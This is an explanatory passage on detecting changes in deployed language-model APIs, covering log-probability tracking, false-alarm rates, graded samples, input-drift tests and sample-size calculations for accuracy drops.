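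Outsiders can also do this cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly requests to 189 *endpoints* (addresses where a company offers a particular model) over more than four months. Each request asked for only one word fragment and the probabilities the model gave to the possible fragments. A program compared the latest 24 results with the previous 24 and looked for unusually large differences. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nearly all of these endpoints ran models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the companies declined to give details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. The method shows that something has probably changed, but not whether the answers are better or worse.

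A daily test also produces false alarms. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a statistical test of whether the model is still the same, in which the tester has to balance false alarms, missed changes and cost. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run once a day, gives about 18 false alarms a year. If the developer tests 24 categories separately each day, that rises to more than one a day on average.

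Any fixed set of questions goes out of date, so the developer also needs fresh samples of real requests, graded by current standards by people or a carefully checked program. These scores combine the effects of every cause, so a change could come from a broken server or from an event in the world, such as the election of a new pope. To separate the causes, the developer can sort the sample by category and server type and, where possible, run the old version on the same requests.

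Input-drift tests compare the mix of requests in two periods, for example with total variation distance or the divergence measures used on Twitter's searches. They need no grading, so they can cover all the traffic. But with so much data, even trivial shifts are statistically significant. If a category grows from 20.0% to 20.2% between two days with a million messages each, the difference is well beyond chance but has little effect on the score. It makes more sense to base the alarm on the most the shift could change the score, using the formula for the largest possible effect.

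Tracking categories of requests can miss a new kind that is still rare, so the developer also needs a way to detect requests unlike any in the record. One way is to measure how similar each new prompt is to its nearest earlier one and choose a threshold that 1% of last month's prompts fell below. If 3% fall below it this week, unfamiliar prompts have become more common. Somebody then has to read a sample of them to find out why, since the cause could be a new feature, a news event or a bot sending nonsense.

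There is no standard method for combining these checks. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards institute NIST. They found broad agreement that developers should monitor systems after release, but few validated methods for doing so. They list how often to monitor among the open questions.

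### How many answers to grade

Grading is the expensive part. Suppose that accuracy on fresh samples has fallen from 90% to 88%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of graded requests needed in each period is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800.

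The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the developer counts whole answers, a standard correction raises the result to about 3,900. If each answer takes three minutes to grade, grading one period takes about 195 hours, or a full working day for 24 people.

The number rises quickly as the drop gets smaller:

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Graded requests per period |
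|---|---|
| 85% | about 700 |
| 88% | about 3,900 |
| 89% | about 15,000 |
| 89.76% (0.8% of requests misrouted, in the Claude example) | about 250,000 |

The last row shows why grading more requests would not have been a practical way to find Anthropic's first fault in early August. Grading requests separately for each type of server would show a drop from 90% to 60% on the wrong servers, and about 30 requests from each type would be enough to detect it. So it can be useful to record which server, software version and settings produced each answer.

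A fixed set needs fewer questions because the developer can compare the two answers to each question. If 3.5% of the answers turned from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, again a net fall of two points, about 1,000 questions would be enough to detect the fall with the same power. Questions whose result stays the same add no noise, whereas two fresh samples also differ because one happens to contain harder questions.

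Individual changes can be informative even when the average barely moves. On a medical exam in Chen and colleagues' revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% of the answers could have changed from right to wrong, with 4.0% changing from wrong to right. A doctor who had relied on some of those answers would care more about the ones that became wrong than about the net fall in accuracy.

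### Why input drift alone shows neither harm nor safety

The checks respond to different changes:

| What changed | Fixed set | Fresh graded samples | Input-drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model or the software around it | Score moves | Score moves | No alarm |
| The mix of questions | Score stays the same | Score moves if some categories are harder | Alarm |
| The right answers | Score stays the same until somebody updates the key | Score falls | No alarm |
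| A new, rare kind of question | Score stays the same | Score barely moves | Usually no alarm |

An input-drift test measures only changes in the questions, so it cannot show whether the answers are good. In the earlier ChatGPT example, 19% of the traffic changed topic, but the score moved by less than a point. An operator who treated every drift alarm as a failure would spend much of their time investigating harmless changes.

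The lack of an alarm doesn't show that the model is unchanged, either. On the day that Claude began inserting Thai characters into English answers, users were asking much the same questions as the day before. Their questions might change later, because people rephrase a request that fails, complain or give up, but only after they have received bad answers.

Drift tests are still useful for deciding where to spend the grading budget. If legal questions have doubled since last month, the developer can have people grade a few hundred of them this week instead of waiting for the overall score to change. The samples must also include some requests from categories that haven't changed, since a fault in the model can appear there first.
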